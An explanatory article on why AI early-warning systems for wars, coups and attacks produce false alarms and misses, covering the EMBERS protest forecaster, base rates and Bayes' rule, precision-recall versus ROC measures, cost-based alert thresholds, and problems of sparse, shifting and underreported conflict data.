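# Errors in AI early-warning systems: sparse historical data, new behaviour and the checking of alerts

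## What is an AI early-warning system, and what kinds of error can it make?

An AI early-warning system is software that scans new data for signs that an attack, coup, war or wave of unrest is coming. Intelligence services, militaries, aid agencies and international organisations use such systems. Each has a warning model, a statistical or AI component that turns the data into a score for a possible future event. When the score passes a set threshold, the system sends a human analyst a notice, called an alert.

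Political scientists were using statistics to estimate which countries were heading for instability long before current AI, and machine learning later let them add news text, satellite images and social media. Two difficulties have persisted throughout. Wars and coups are rare, so a model has few past cases to learn from, and people who plan attacks have good reason to do something that no past case contains. Both difficulties lead to false alarms, where the system issues an alert but no event follows, and missed events, which happen without an alert.

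### Warning in intelligence work

In intelligence work, a warning has to do more than predict correctly. Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, a paper from the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, says the purpose of warning analysis is to tell officials about a threat early and convincingly enough that they can prevent or limit the damage. An accurate forecast can fail to do this. Davis reads the public record as showing that intelligence services warned of a major al-Qaeda attack before 11 September 2001, and that officials received and believed the warning but did not take protective measures to match it.

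The warning of 2001 was strategic. A strategic warning is about a change in the level or character of a threat, and it comes well before any sign of a particular incident, so that officials can decide what to prepare for. Davis compares the official to a householder who cannot know which night the burglar will come but can buy better locks. A tactical warning is about a single incident, including who will strike, where, when and how.

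Warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine moved from strategic to tactical. According to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024), American and British intelligence gave their governments strategic warning three months ahead. Troop movements towards the border then gave an intermediate, "operational" warning. Tactical warning came on 19 February, days before the first bombardment, when Russian forces set up field hospitals near the border. Troop movements and field hospitals are both indicators, meaning observable things that analysts think make an event more or less likely. Systems that detect missiles already in flight are at the tactical extreme, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that in the United States they are semi-automated.

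In *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) surveyed decades of American writing on warning and found contradictory definitions of strategic and tactical warning. Some writers separate the two by time, others by the rank of the official who receives the warning. Cynthia Grabo, who wrote the standard Cold War handbook, thought tactical warning was not a job for national intelligence. Proctor would drop both terms. Davis's definition is still the most convenient for judging a model, because it depends on how specific the warning is, which anyone can see in the model's output.

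### The path of one alert

EMBERS, a system that forecast protests in Latin America, is a good example to trace from start to finish because its builders published a lot about it. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded the work, and the system ran around the clock from 2012. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reproduces one of its alerts, which forecast a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February 2014 by people from the business sector over economic policy.

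The raw data for that alert came from the news, blogs, tweets, food prices and exchange rates that EMBERS collected. The system's software then worked out which places a text referred to and turned phrases such as "next Saturday" into dates.

A model also needs a record of past events, and deciding what goes into that record is called labelling. For EMBERS, analysts at the MITRE corporation compiled a monthly catalogue of events from the leading newspapers of ten countries and scored the forecasts against it. For wars, the label often depends on a count of deaths. *Machine Learning for Intelligence* (Voutaz, 2025), a review from the Swiss defence procurement office, gives the rule of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which labels a country-year 1 if it contains an ongoing conflict with more than 25 battle deaths, and 0 otherwise.

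Several models then analysed the EMBERS data in parallel. One searched for open calls to protest. Another started with a short list of keywords and used Twitter to find new words associated with unrest, which is how it detected Venezuelan protests over a shortage of toilet paper. A third ran regressions on prices, news volume and other indicators, and a simple baseline model made forecasts from historical data alone. A final component merged duplicates and suppressed the weaker forecasts. Analysts could adjust the threshold at this last stage to receive more or fewer alerts.

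The Caracas analyst received the alert as a paragraph in English. Besides the forecast, it listed five similar warnings from the previous two days, a newspaper article dated 17 February and the politicians involved. Because it included that article, this version of the alert came at most a day before the event it forecast.

Muthiah and colleagues found that some government analysts wanted as many alerts as possible and filtered them themselves, while others followed a single country or research question and wanted only the forecasts most likely to be right. After analysts assess the alerts, an official with the power to act decides whether to respond. Copple uses the strategist Thomas Mahnken's chain of four links: whether a state observes the enemy's action, whether analysts interpret it correctly, whether decision-makers act, and whether their action helps. A warning model can improve the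 first two links but has little influence on the last two.

### Three designs

Most published conflict-forecasting systems learn from labelled past events. The developer gives the model facts about many country-months or map squares, with a label for what followed each one, and the model finds the combinations of facts that tended to come before violence. A model trained this way needs past examples of the kind of event it is meant to forecast. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes the usual design, in which separate components cover themes such as geography, demography and the economy, and the system combines them. Its own forecasts use only the history of violence in each place and its surroundings, and they come from an ensemble, which is a group of models whose outputs are merged.

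An anomaly detector avoids that need by learning only what is normal. Hung, Xie and Fuchs, in *Intention-based Behavioral Anomaly Detection*, give the example of the US Coast Guard, which has to pick out suspicious vessels in busy ports. Suspicious tracks are very scarce, but there are enormous public records of ordinary traffic, so the model learns ordinary traffic and flags whatever fits it badly. IARPA has funded the same idea for people on land. Its HAYSTAC programme studies normal human movement, which *Geospatial Trajectory Generation via Efficient Abduction* (2024) represents as agents travelling between locations in a city such as Knoxville. *BeSTAD* (2025), also funded by IARPA, searches mobility data for departures from normal patterns. Voutaz suggests that an agency that cannot read encrypted messages can still map who contacts whom and look for sudden changes in that network.

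An anomaly is only an observation that differs from past data. A ship that leaves its usual lane may be smuggling or avoiding a storm. The detector has no label for "attack", so the analyst cannot tell from its output which explanation is correct.

Large language models, the third design, take in text and reason about it in words. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025), they can apply general knowledge across subjects, whereas older models need engineering for each new task. In a typical set-up, described in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave a model a file on the past 60 days of a conflict and asked whether deaths over the next 14 days would exceed 130% of the recent two-week level. The file included scores from two conventional machine-learning models, so the designs can be combined. With models from 2024, the best version caught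 about two thirds of the escalations but raised many false alarms. US intelligence agencies already use language models for an earlier step, summarising open-source material for analysts. The CIA's system for this, Osiris, is in use across all 18 agencies, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*.

### What the systems try to forecast

The claim that "AI can predict conflict" leaves out what the AI predicts and how far ahead. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) sorts existing models by these two criteria. The study is a joint product of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute.

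Some models give each country a score for its instability over the coming years. These models cover the whole world, but their scores can be obvious, and few officials need a model to know that Niger is less stable than Denmark. Other models forecast the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, months ahead. The rest use satellite images and social media to forecast where events will happen, days to weeks ahead, mostly in narrow areas such as Ukraine or the Taiwan Strait. These time ranges come from the study's summary table. The ranges in its text are shorter, with weeks for the outcomes of expected events and often a week or less for locations.

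Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints. Some of their interviewees doubted that AI would ever forecast a conflict years ahead or identify the moment one breaks out. The study is based on interviews and a literature review, with no tests of its own, and AI models have become much stronger since. But a better model does not by itself remove the two obstacles the study identifies, which are scarce data and the private decisions of leaders. The researchers saw more promise in using AI to track risk indicators and work out what might follow a shock that has just happened.

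### Counting the errors

For every case it covers, a system either sends an alert or sends no alert, and the event then either happens or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. In an invented example, a system checks 50 countries every month for 20 months, which gives 1,000 cases, and violence breaks out in 20 of those cases.

| | Event followed | No event followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
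| Alert | 12 hits | 38 false alarms | 50 |
| No alert | 8 misses | 942 correct silences | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that were followed by the event (12 of 50, or 24%). Recall is the share of events that had an alert beforehand (12 of 20, or 60%). The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without the event that still produced an alert (38 of 980, or about 4%). This rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that were false, which is 76% here. The two differ so much because the base rate, the frequency of the event among all cases, is only 2%.

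Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. If the operators of this system lowered it until 150 alerts went out and 16 of the 20 events had one, recall would rise to 80% and precision would fall to about 11%. Which setting is better depends on how serious a miss is compared with a wasted investigation, and the model contains no information about that.

The probabilities behind the alerts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 10% probability happen about one time in ten. Good calibration is valuable but not sufficient. A model that gave each of the 1,000 cases a probability of 2% would be perfectly calibrated in this example but useless, because it would never single out a country.

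Muthiah and colleagues report that EMBERS had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.80 at month 12, 0.94 and 0.65 at month 24, and 0.87 and 0.79 at month 36. These are good figures, but the events it forecast occurred hundreds of times a month and their organisers often advertised them. EMBERS missed the start of the mass protests in Brazil in June 2013 but then forecast them well. About 68% of its alerts during those protests came from the model that looks for public calls to protest, which a surprise attack would not provide.

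The table also helps in interpreting success stories. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention Raven Sentry, a US military system that predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, and the company Rhombus Power, whose AI reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A correct prediction adds to only one cell of the table, and we can't work out how often the same system was wrong without the other cells.

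### Where the errors enter

Some errors come from the data. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that in some regions nobody may be collecting any. In other cases, an adversary hides or falsifies information. When the Japanese fleet sailed for Pearl Harbor in 1941, it kept radio silence while stations on land sent false radio traffic. Copple recounts that a US Navy intelligence officer assumed the carriers were still in Japanese waters. A model given the same intercepts would have had the same misleading evidence.

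Labels also introduce errors. Under the Joint Research Centre's rule, a year with 25 battle deaths counts as peace while a year with 26 can count as conflict, so a model learns to treat two nearly identical situations as opposites. The rule also covers ongoing wars, so a model can do well by predicting that wars will continue, without predicting any onsets, meaning the start of violence in a place previously at peace. Scoring rules matter as much as labels. EMBERS got credit for an alert that came before the newspaper report of a protest, even if the protest had already happened.

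The model may then learn a pattern that holds in one place and apply it in another. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the example of subsidies, where the price of bread matters for unrest in Egypt but oil matters more in Nigeria. A model that applied the Egyptian pattern to Nigeria could raise a false alarm about bread and miss a crisis over fuel. The alert threshold determines which of the model's existing mistakes reach the analyst as false alarms and which stay hidden as misses.

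The last step is human interpretation. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, uses the Chinese exercises around Taiwan in May 2024 to distinguish detection from interpretation. Everyone could see the ships and aircraft, but it was unclear whether they meant a political signal, coercion or preparation for war. A person can also dismiss a correct detection. At 7:02 on the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, radar on Oahu detected the incoming aircraft, but the officer who took the operators' call told them to disregard it because he believed the planes were American bombers. The table would count this as a hit for the sensor, even though the detection gave the people in the harbour no warning.

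### What the public can examine

Outsiders can seldom trace errors in this way for the systems that matter most, because intelligence services and militaries keep most of theirs secret. Some deployed systems can be studied, and HCSS's *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems* (2022) analyses eleven used by governments, international organisations and charities. Most public evidence, though, comes from academic conflict forecasting, which uses open data and has no access to intercepts or agents' reports. Such material might help a secret system perform better, or might make it easier to deceive. Even the open systems are hard to compare. *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* (Rød, Gåsste and Hegre, 2024) found that key parameters vary considerably between systems and that data and code are often hard to obtain, although the systems largely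 agree on which countries are at highest risk.

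## Why are most alerts about rare events false, even from an accurate model?

In the invented example of 50 countries, most alerts were false because the events were rare, and most alerts would still be false with a much better model.

Suppose a system monitors 200 districts for 50 weeks. That makes 10,000 district-weeks, and attacks happen in 10 of them. The model has a recall of 90%, so the system sends an alert before 9 of the 10 attacks. Its false-alarm rate is 1%, so the system also sends about 100 false alerts in the 9,990 district-weeks without attacks. Of the about 109 alerts, 9 are true, so precision is about 8%.

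### Bayes' rule

This arithmetic is a case of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. The prior odds, meaning the odds of an attack in a given district-week before any alert, are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999.

The number of true alerts is the number of attacks times the recall. The number of false alerts is the number of quiet district-weeks times the false-alarm rate. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that an alert is true, which are the posterior odds:

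posterior odds = prior odds × (recall ÷ false-alarm rate)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio of an alert, which is how many times more likely an alert is if an attack is coming than if it is not. Here it is 90% ÷ 1%, or 90. The posterior odds are therefore 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11, so roughly one alert in twelve is true.

An alert from this system is strong evidence of an attack because it multiplies the odds by 90, but those odds were very low to begin with. If attacks were ten times as common, with 100 in the 10,000 district-weeks, the same model would produce 90 true alerts and 99 false ones, and its precision would be 48%. Precision measured where events are frequent, as with the protests that EMBERS forecast, therefore can't be assumed to hold where events are rare.

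People often mistake a large likelihood ratio for a high probability. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) equates this with the prosecutor's fallacy, the argument that a suspect must be guilty because an innocent person would be so unlikely to match. With DNA evidence, the conclusion is often still right because a standard profile has a likelihood ratio of around a trillion. Even if the prior odds of guilt are one in a million, the posterior odds are about a million to one in favour of guilt. No warning model has a likelihood ratio close to a trillion.

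For half of the alerts in the district example to be true, the likelihood ratio would have to be 999, which at the same recall means cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.09%. Stefan Axelsson made the same argument in 2000 about software that detects intruders on computer networks. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisited the argument and found that the field still had no clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate must be.

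### Why the usual scores look excellent

The district model classifies 9,899 of the 10,000 district-weeks correctly, so its accuracy is 99%. A system that never sent an alert would score 99.9%. Accuracy is nearly useless for judging predictions of rare events because district-weeks without an event make up almost all of the total.

A more respected measure is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) explains that the ROC curve does not change with the ratio of events to non-events. Recall depends only on the events and the false-alarm rate only on the non-events, so the district model has the same curve whether there are 10 attacks or 100. A false-alarm rate of 1%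 is close to the left-hand edge of the plot, where the best models are, but the plot doesn't show that this rate means 100 false alerts for every 9 true ones.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall instead, so the false alerts are visible. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, point out that the precision of a model that guesses equals the base rate. In the district example that would be 0.1%, so a precision of 8% is much better than guessing but still far from certainty.

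Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, gives a real example from finance of the gap between the two measures. Singh tried to forecast when a statistical test would begin to flag a share price as accelerating too fast for ordinary fluctuation. The data covered 350 American stocks from 2004 to 2011, leaving out stocks that the test was already flagging. Over a horizon of five trading days, the main model had an ROC area of 0.817, which seems good. Its average precision, a one-number summary of the precision-recall curve, was 0.021, which is 5.8 times the base rate of 0.37% but still very low.

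The precision-recall curve can also mislead, because it depends on the base rate in the test data. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) warns that the share of events in a test set often differs from the share in real use. It recommends measuring recall and the false-alarm rate on the test set, then using them to calculate precision for the expected base rate.

The area under the precision-recall curve is not always better than the ROC area for choosing between models when events are rare, as McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They found 424 papers claiming that it is, 167 of them with no citation. The precision-recall area gives extra weight to mistakes among the highest-scoring cases, while the ROC area weights all mistakes equally. If missing an event is very harmful, the operator will set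 a low threshold, and the mistakes that matter are events with low scores. McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area for that situation.

They also found that the precision-recall area favours groups in which events are common. In one of their simulations, two groups had event rates of 5% and 1%, and selecting for this area made the model worse at ranking cases in the 1% group. A developer who chose a warning model this way might get one that ranks weeks well in already violent districts but poorly in peaceful ones, where a warning would be most useful. A sensible compromise is to show users the precision-recall curve, calculated for their own base rate, but not to choose the model by its area alone.

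### Choosing the threshold

Here are three possible alert thresholds for the district system, with invented results. The last three columns give the total harm from errors, measured in wasted checks, if a missed attack is as bad as 10, 50 or 1,000 wasted checks.

| Threshold | Attacks with an alert | False alerts | Precision | Cost if a miss = 10 | Cost if a miss = 50 | Cost if a miss = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
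| High | 6 of 10 | 20 | 23% | 60 | 220 | 4,020 |
| Medium | 9 of 10 | 100 | 8% | 110 | 150 | 1,100 |
| Low | 10 of 10 | 500 | 2% | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Each threshold has the lowest figure in one of the three columns. The high threshold has the best precision but is by far the worst choice if a missed attack would be catastrophic. Moving from the medium to the low threshold catches one more attack but adds 400 false alerts, so only about 0.25% of the extra alerts are real, well below the 2% average.

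The best threshold follows from the two costs. Let p be the probability of an attack, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Sending an alert costs (1 − p) × F on average, because it is a mistake only if no attack comes. Staying silent costs p × M on average. An alert is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should send an alert whenever the probability of an event is above 1/51, or about 2%. The common default of 50% is right only when the two errors are equally bad. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes setting the threshold this way for teams that monitor company networks for intrusions. It adds a safety margin so that a very uncertain case just below the threshold still goes to a person.

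*Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) states the same rule for blood tests in terms of evidence. A score justifies an alert only if its likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against an event multiplied by F ÷ M. In the district example, that threshold is 999 ÷ 50, or about 20. If attacks became rarer, the same alert would need stronger evidence.

All this assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical example in which a missed diagnosis is twice as bad as a false one, so the threshold is one third. One group of patients has a true risk of 40%, which is above the threshold. An overconfident model, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 or 100%, gives them 23%, which is below it, so the benefit of choosing the threshold carefully disappears.

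### Setting a budget for false alarms

In security work, few officials will put a number on M. They may find it easier to say how many false alerts their staff can handle, and a developer can then set the threshold to stay within that limit.

Singh tested this approach on the stock data. For each budget, he chose a threshold on one period and applied it unchanged to a later one. He merged alerts about the same stock within five days and counted how many onsets had at least one alert beforehand. Counting by onset matters because systems often score the same case repeatedly. *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (2021) notes that if every prediction counts separately, recall can look low even when users had a warning of every event.

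These results are for forecasts ten trading days ahead. A security-year is one stock watched for one year. Singh trained one model on a small sample with extra weight on the rare onsets, and the other on all the data.

| Budget (false alerts per security-year) | Recall, small-sample model | Actual false alerts | Recall, full-data model | Actual false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.5% | 0.61 | 15.3% | 1.16 |
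| 1 | 24.1% | 1.03 | 25.1% | 1.51 |
| 2 | 42.5% | 1.64 | 40.5% | 1.84 |

The small-sample model exceeded the tightest false-alert budget by 22%, almost exactly met the middle one and came in 18% under the loosest. The full-data model produced more than twice as many false alerts as the tightest budget allowed. Singh attributes this to a change in the distribution of scores in the later period, which meant that the frozen threshold let through a different number of cases.

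A budget of one false alert per stock per year allows about 350 false alerts a year across 350 stocks, and the system still missed three quarters of the onsets. These percentages can't be applied to attacks or coups, because finance has daily share prices for every company and a formula that defines the event. The false-alert rate would probably drift from its budget in those fields too, since any threshold set on past scores depends on future scores being similar.

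### More data, more coincidences

Monitoring more things and requiring several suspicious signs at once can still fail to prevent false alarms. Pollanen explains why using a hypothetical surveillance system that monitors 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited, payments made and people contacted. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching a suspicious profile on any one attribute, and the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches.

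Suppose a system flags anyone who matches at least 15 of 1,000 attributes, and an innocent person has an independent 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of an innocent person matching 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But the system accepts any 15, and there are an enormous number of ways to choose 15 attributes from 1,000. An innocent person has 5 matches on average (1,000 × 0.5%), and by the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare coincidences, about 1 person in 4,400 will have 15 or more. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 226 of them. If the city also contained 10 attackers and the system flagged them all, only about 4% of the flagged people would be attackers.

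The number of false alerts grows in proportion to the number of people watched, but much faster with the number of attributes. If the operators doubled the attributes to 2,000 and kept the threshold at 15, the same formula would give about 83,000 false alerts instead of 226. If they raised the threshold, they would miss more real attackers, and Pollanen calculates that this would delay the problem only briefly if the data keep growing. In his border-security example, where the data grow by 50% a year, a system with a threshold of 5 matches becomes unreliable after about 4 years. Doubling the threshold to 10 extends that to only 5.7 years.

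Two features of real data increase the number of false alerts. First, attributes tend to be correlated. Someone who passes one suspicious address every day on the way to work probably passes several. The average number of matches stays the same, but large clusters of matches become more common. Second, some people are watched more closely than others. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people, with match rates of 0.5% and 2% per attribute. With 100 attributes and a threshold of 3 matches, the more heavily watched neighbourhood gets about 32,300 false alerts and the other about 1,400.

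Pollanen had no operational surveillance data to test this on, and his treatment of correlation is approximate. His claim that better algorithms cannot prevent the failure is too strong outside his model, which counts every match equally. A trained model can give more weight to informative attributes and ignore the rest, although it needs past cases to learn which attributes are informative.

### When a mostly wrong alert is still useful

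A precision of 8% can still be useful. The chance of an attack in a given district-week is 1 in 1,000 before an alert and about 1 in 12 after one. If each check takes an analyst an hour, checking the 109 alerts takes 109 hours and finds 9 of the 10 attacks, while checking every district-week would take 10,000 hours.

The probability needed to justify acting on an alert depends on the action. Evacuating a town on an 8% chance would be hard to justify for most threats, because a false alarm would be hugely expensive. Requesting a satellite image costs little, so the threshold rule justifies it at a much lower probability. If the image supports the alert, the odds rise again and stronger action may become reasonable.

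In the European Union, national units automatically compare air passengers' booking records with police databases and risk criteria, and a person must review every match. In a review of the system, the European Commission (2020) reported that automated processing flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019 and that reviewers referred 0.11% of all passengers to the authorities. In 2018 the figures were 0.25% and 0.04%. Reviewers therefore discarded about 81% of the flags in 2019 and 84% in 2018.

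In 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU considered whether a system with so many false matches was suitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime. The judges put the error rate at five in six or more and called it "fairly substantial", but ruled that it did not make the system unsuitable, because the system had already identified some dangerous passengers. They added that its suitability essentially depends on the human review working properly. The digital-rights group EDRi disagreed, arguing in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* that the same error rate should have been ample evidence against the system.

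The Court has the stronger argument on this narrow point. For a target as rare as a terrorist on a plane, being right one time in six would be impressive. But the figures cover matches that survived a review, which is much weaker than proof of a crime, and they leave out dangerous passengers the system never flagged. The check also places little burden on the state, but it reduces innocent travellers' privacy, and a reviewer who has just discarded a hundred false matches may not look closely at the next one.

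## What goes wrong when a model has few past cases to learn from?

The district model's recall of 90% and false-alarm rate of 1% were assumptions made for the example. A real developer has to estimate a model's performance from past cases, and there are few past cases of wars and coups. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, compiled data on every pair of countries for each year since the Second World War. The two countries were at war in only 1,042 of the 303,814 cases (0.34%).

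The peaceful cases do little to make up for this. Many are pairs such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia, which have almost nothing to do with each other. King and Zeng studied logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of indicators into a probability p. They showed that, other things being equal, a case adds to the precision of the weights in proportion to p × (1 − p). A case with a probability of 30% adds about 70 times as much as one with 0.3%, and cases with higher probabilities are more often events. They also found that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events, even with thousands of cases.

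The number of events can look larger than it is. If a model treats each map square in each month as a separate case, a single three-year war across ten squares can produce up to 360 positive cases.

### Coincidences that look like patterns

An invented dataset has 5 coups, 1,000 quiet country-years and 200 yes-or-no indicators. The indicators have nothing to do with coups, and each is present at random half the time. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of being present before all five coups, so this will happen by chance for about six of the 200.

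A model could learn to send an alert whenever those six are present together. On the past data, this rule catches all 5 coups and raises only about 16 false alarms in 1,000 quiet years, giving it a likelihood ratio of 64. On future data, it will catch about one coup in 64 and flag about one quiet year in 64, so its alerts will be worthless. The model has overfitted, which means it has learned coincidences in its training data.

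Perfect matches by chance quickly become less likely as the number of events grows. With 20 coups, the chance that a random indicator precedes all of them is about one in a million. But about four of the 200 indicators would still precede at least 15 of the 20 by chance.

The usual defence is to score the model on cases it did not see in training. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, did this for forecasts of conflict deaths in 13,110 map squares across Africa and the Middle East. In their training data, fewer than 0.4% of the squares had any deaths in an average month. Some settings of their models overfitted strongly, so they lowered each setting's score on unseen data by half the gap between that score and its training score. A setting that scored 0.90 in training and 0.50 on unseen data would drop to 0.30. It would then rank below a setting that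 scored 0.60 in training and 0.48 on unseen data, which would drop to 0.42.

### Events of different kinds

If there are too few past coups to train a model on, a developer can add rebellions, riots and border clashes to the training data. This gives the model more cases, but the events may have different causes. Discontent among officers might come before a coup, while troop movements might come before an invasion. A model that treats both events as "conflict" may give each indicator an average weight that predicts neither event well.

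Splitting conflict data by type has not helped much in practice. In *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction*, Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues (2025) grouped African conflict events into 5,659 chains of related violence and described each chain by 22 indicators, such as population, roads and rainfall. The chains fell into three types: major unrest, local conflict, and sporadic or spillover violence. The researchers then trained models to predict whether a conflict would be small, medium or large. Models trained on a single type mostly did worse, or only slightly better, than a model trained on all the data.

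Mittermaier and colleagues got a similar result when they divided their map into six regions, each with at least 1,000 square-months of deadly violence, and trained separate regional models. Together, these models did slightly worse than the single model for the whole area.

So for this sort of data, pooling seems to be the better bet. I would not stretch that to every warning problem, though.

Kushwaha and colleagues predicted the size of conflicts that had already begun, not whether new ones would start. Their conflict types reflect background conditions and don't capture who was fighting or why.

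### Changing labels and unreported violence

The Global Terrorism Database, which the American research consortium START compiles, recorded more than 5,000 attacks in 2011 and more than 8,400 in 2012. START warned that these figures probably overstate the rise, because it changed its methods in 2012 and became better at finding attacks. START's *History of the GTD* describes earlier breaks in the data around 1997 and 2008. A model trained on data from before and after the 2012 change, without a correction, could attribute the apparent rise to anything else that was growing at the time, such as smartphone ownership.

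Researchers disagreed publicly about how much this mattered. Critics writing on the political science site Good Authority, in *Government data exaggerate the increase in terrorist attacks*, attributed most of the apparent surge in suicide attacks to the new methods. START's researchers replied on the same site, in *Global terrorism data show that the reach of terrorism is expanding*, that they do not rely on global totals alone and that the spread of attacks across places is a more robust measure. That may be a good defence of their own analysis, but it doesn't help a developer whose model uses the raw counts as labels.

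The two main human-coded records of conflict events, ACLED and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), can also disagree about the same violence. Öberg and Yilmaz's *Measurement issues in conflict event data* examines cases in which critics had contrasted the two, and attributes most of the differences to secondary coding rules, standards for judging sources, and the critics' misrepresentation of UCDP's data. Some labelling problems are avoidable. For example, UCDP's event data include years with fewer than 25 deaths, so a developer can train on the number of deaths instead of labelling a year with 24 deaths as peace.

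Unreported violence is harder to deal with because it leaves a zero in the data, just as peace does. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024), in *The underreported death toll of wars*, cite a study which found that international news covered only 28.5% of deadly insurgent attacks in Afghanistan in 2008. If a model gives a high score to a district with unreported attacks, training treats the score as a mistake and lowers it.

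Gaps in reporting can also create a false indicator. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, describe a dispute over whether mobile phones increase violence in Africa. One pair of researchers found more violence where there was phone coverage and argued that phones help armed groups to organise. A critic replied that phones also help witnesses to reach journalists, so the difference might only reflect more reporting. The pair then added invented attacks to the data for areas without coverage, and the link remained even when they assumed that up to 25% of events there were missing. Their explanation may well be right, but a model trained on the same data cannot distinguish more violence from more reporting.

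Some reports arrive late. Razakason and colleagues downloaded ACLED's African data every week for almost a year. The file of 30 June 2024 contained 445 events for the week of 17 June, and by December the figure for that week had risen to 870. Reports of deadlier events arrived faster, while those from more restrictive political environments tended to arrive more slowly. A live model that treats the latest figures as complete will therefore show violence falling when it may be steady or rising. A test on the finished historical data won't reveal this problem, but developers can detect it by saving each week's file and testing the model on the data as they stood at the time.

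### What the model is trained to minimise

Training adjusts a model until its error on past cases is as small as possible, and there are several ways to measure error. When almost every outcome is zero, the choice of measure can determine the forecast.

If a district has a 1% chance of 120 deaths next month and a 99% chance of none, the mean is 1.2 deaths and the median is 0. Measured by absolute error, the size of the miss in either direction, a forecast of 0 is off by 1.2 on average. A forecast of 1.2 is off by 1.2 if there are no deaths and by 118.8 if there are 120, for an average of about 2.4. A model scored on absolute error therefore does best by predicting zero for every district where violence is less likely than not.

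Mittermaier and colleagues reduced each of their forecasts to its single most likely number of deaths and compared these numbers with a forecast of zero deaths everywhere. In 2018, 2022 and 2023, the zero forecast had a lower mean absolute error than all three of their models.

Mean squared error is lowest when the forecast equals the mean, so the forecast of 1.2 scores slightly better than a forecast of zero, with 142.6 against 144. Squaring the errors also gives extreme cases a lot of weight. In 2021 a few outliers dominated the results so much that every forecast Mittermaier and colleagues compared, including the zero forecast, had a mean squared error between 81,843 and 81,845.

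A better approach is to forecast a probability for each possible outcome and score the whole forecast. The team's three models beat the zero forecast in all six test years on the continuous ranked probability score, which measures forecasts this way. The models work in two stages. The first estimates the chance of any deaths, and the second, trained only on cases with deaths, estimates how many there would be. If the first stage gives 3%, 30 of the 1,000 simulated outcomes come from the second stage and the other 970 are zeros. The user can therefore see the 3% chance, which a single best guess would round to zero.

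Other developers instead change the penalties for errors. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes a neural network whose error measures give more weight to rare events and hard cases. This stops the model from always predicting zero, but the extra weight on events can also inflate the predicted probabilities.

### Rebalancing and its correction

Many developers change the training data so that events are no longer rare. The simplest method, undersampling, keeps every event but only a random fraction of the non-events. King and Zeng recommended it to save money on data collection. A researcher adding an expensive new indicator can collect it for all the wars and a small sample of the peaceful cases, saving up to 99% of the variable costs with little loss of precision.

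The scores then need correcting. If s is 1%, the training data contain all the attacks but only one in a hundred of the quiet weeks, so the odds of an attack are 100 times higher there than in reality. The correction reverses this:

true odds = s × the model's odds

A score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1% gives 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. In the same way, a score of 90% means a true probability of about 8%, and a score of 99% means about 50%. An operator who skipped this correction and set the alert threshold at 2% would send alerts at true probabilities as low as about 0.02%.

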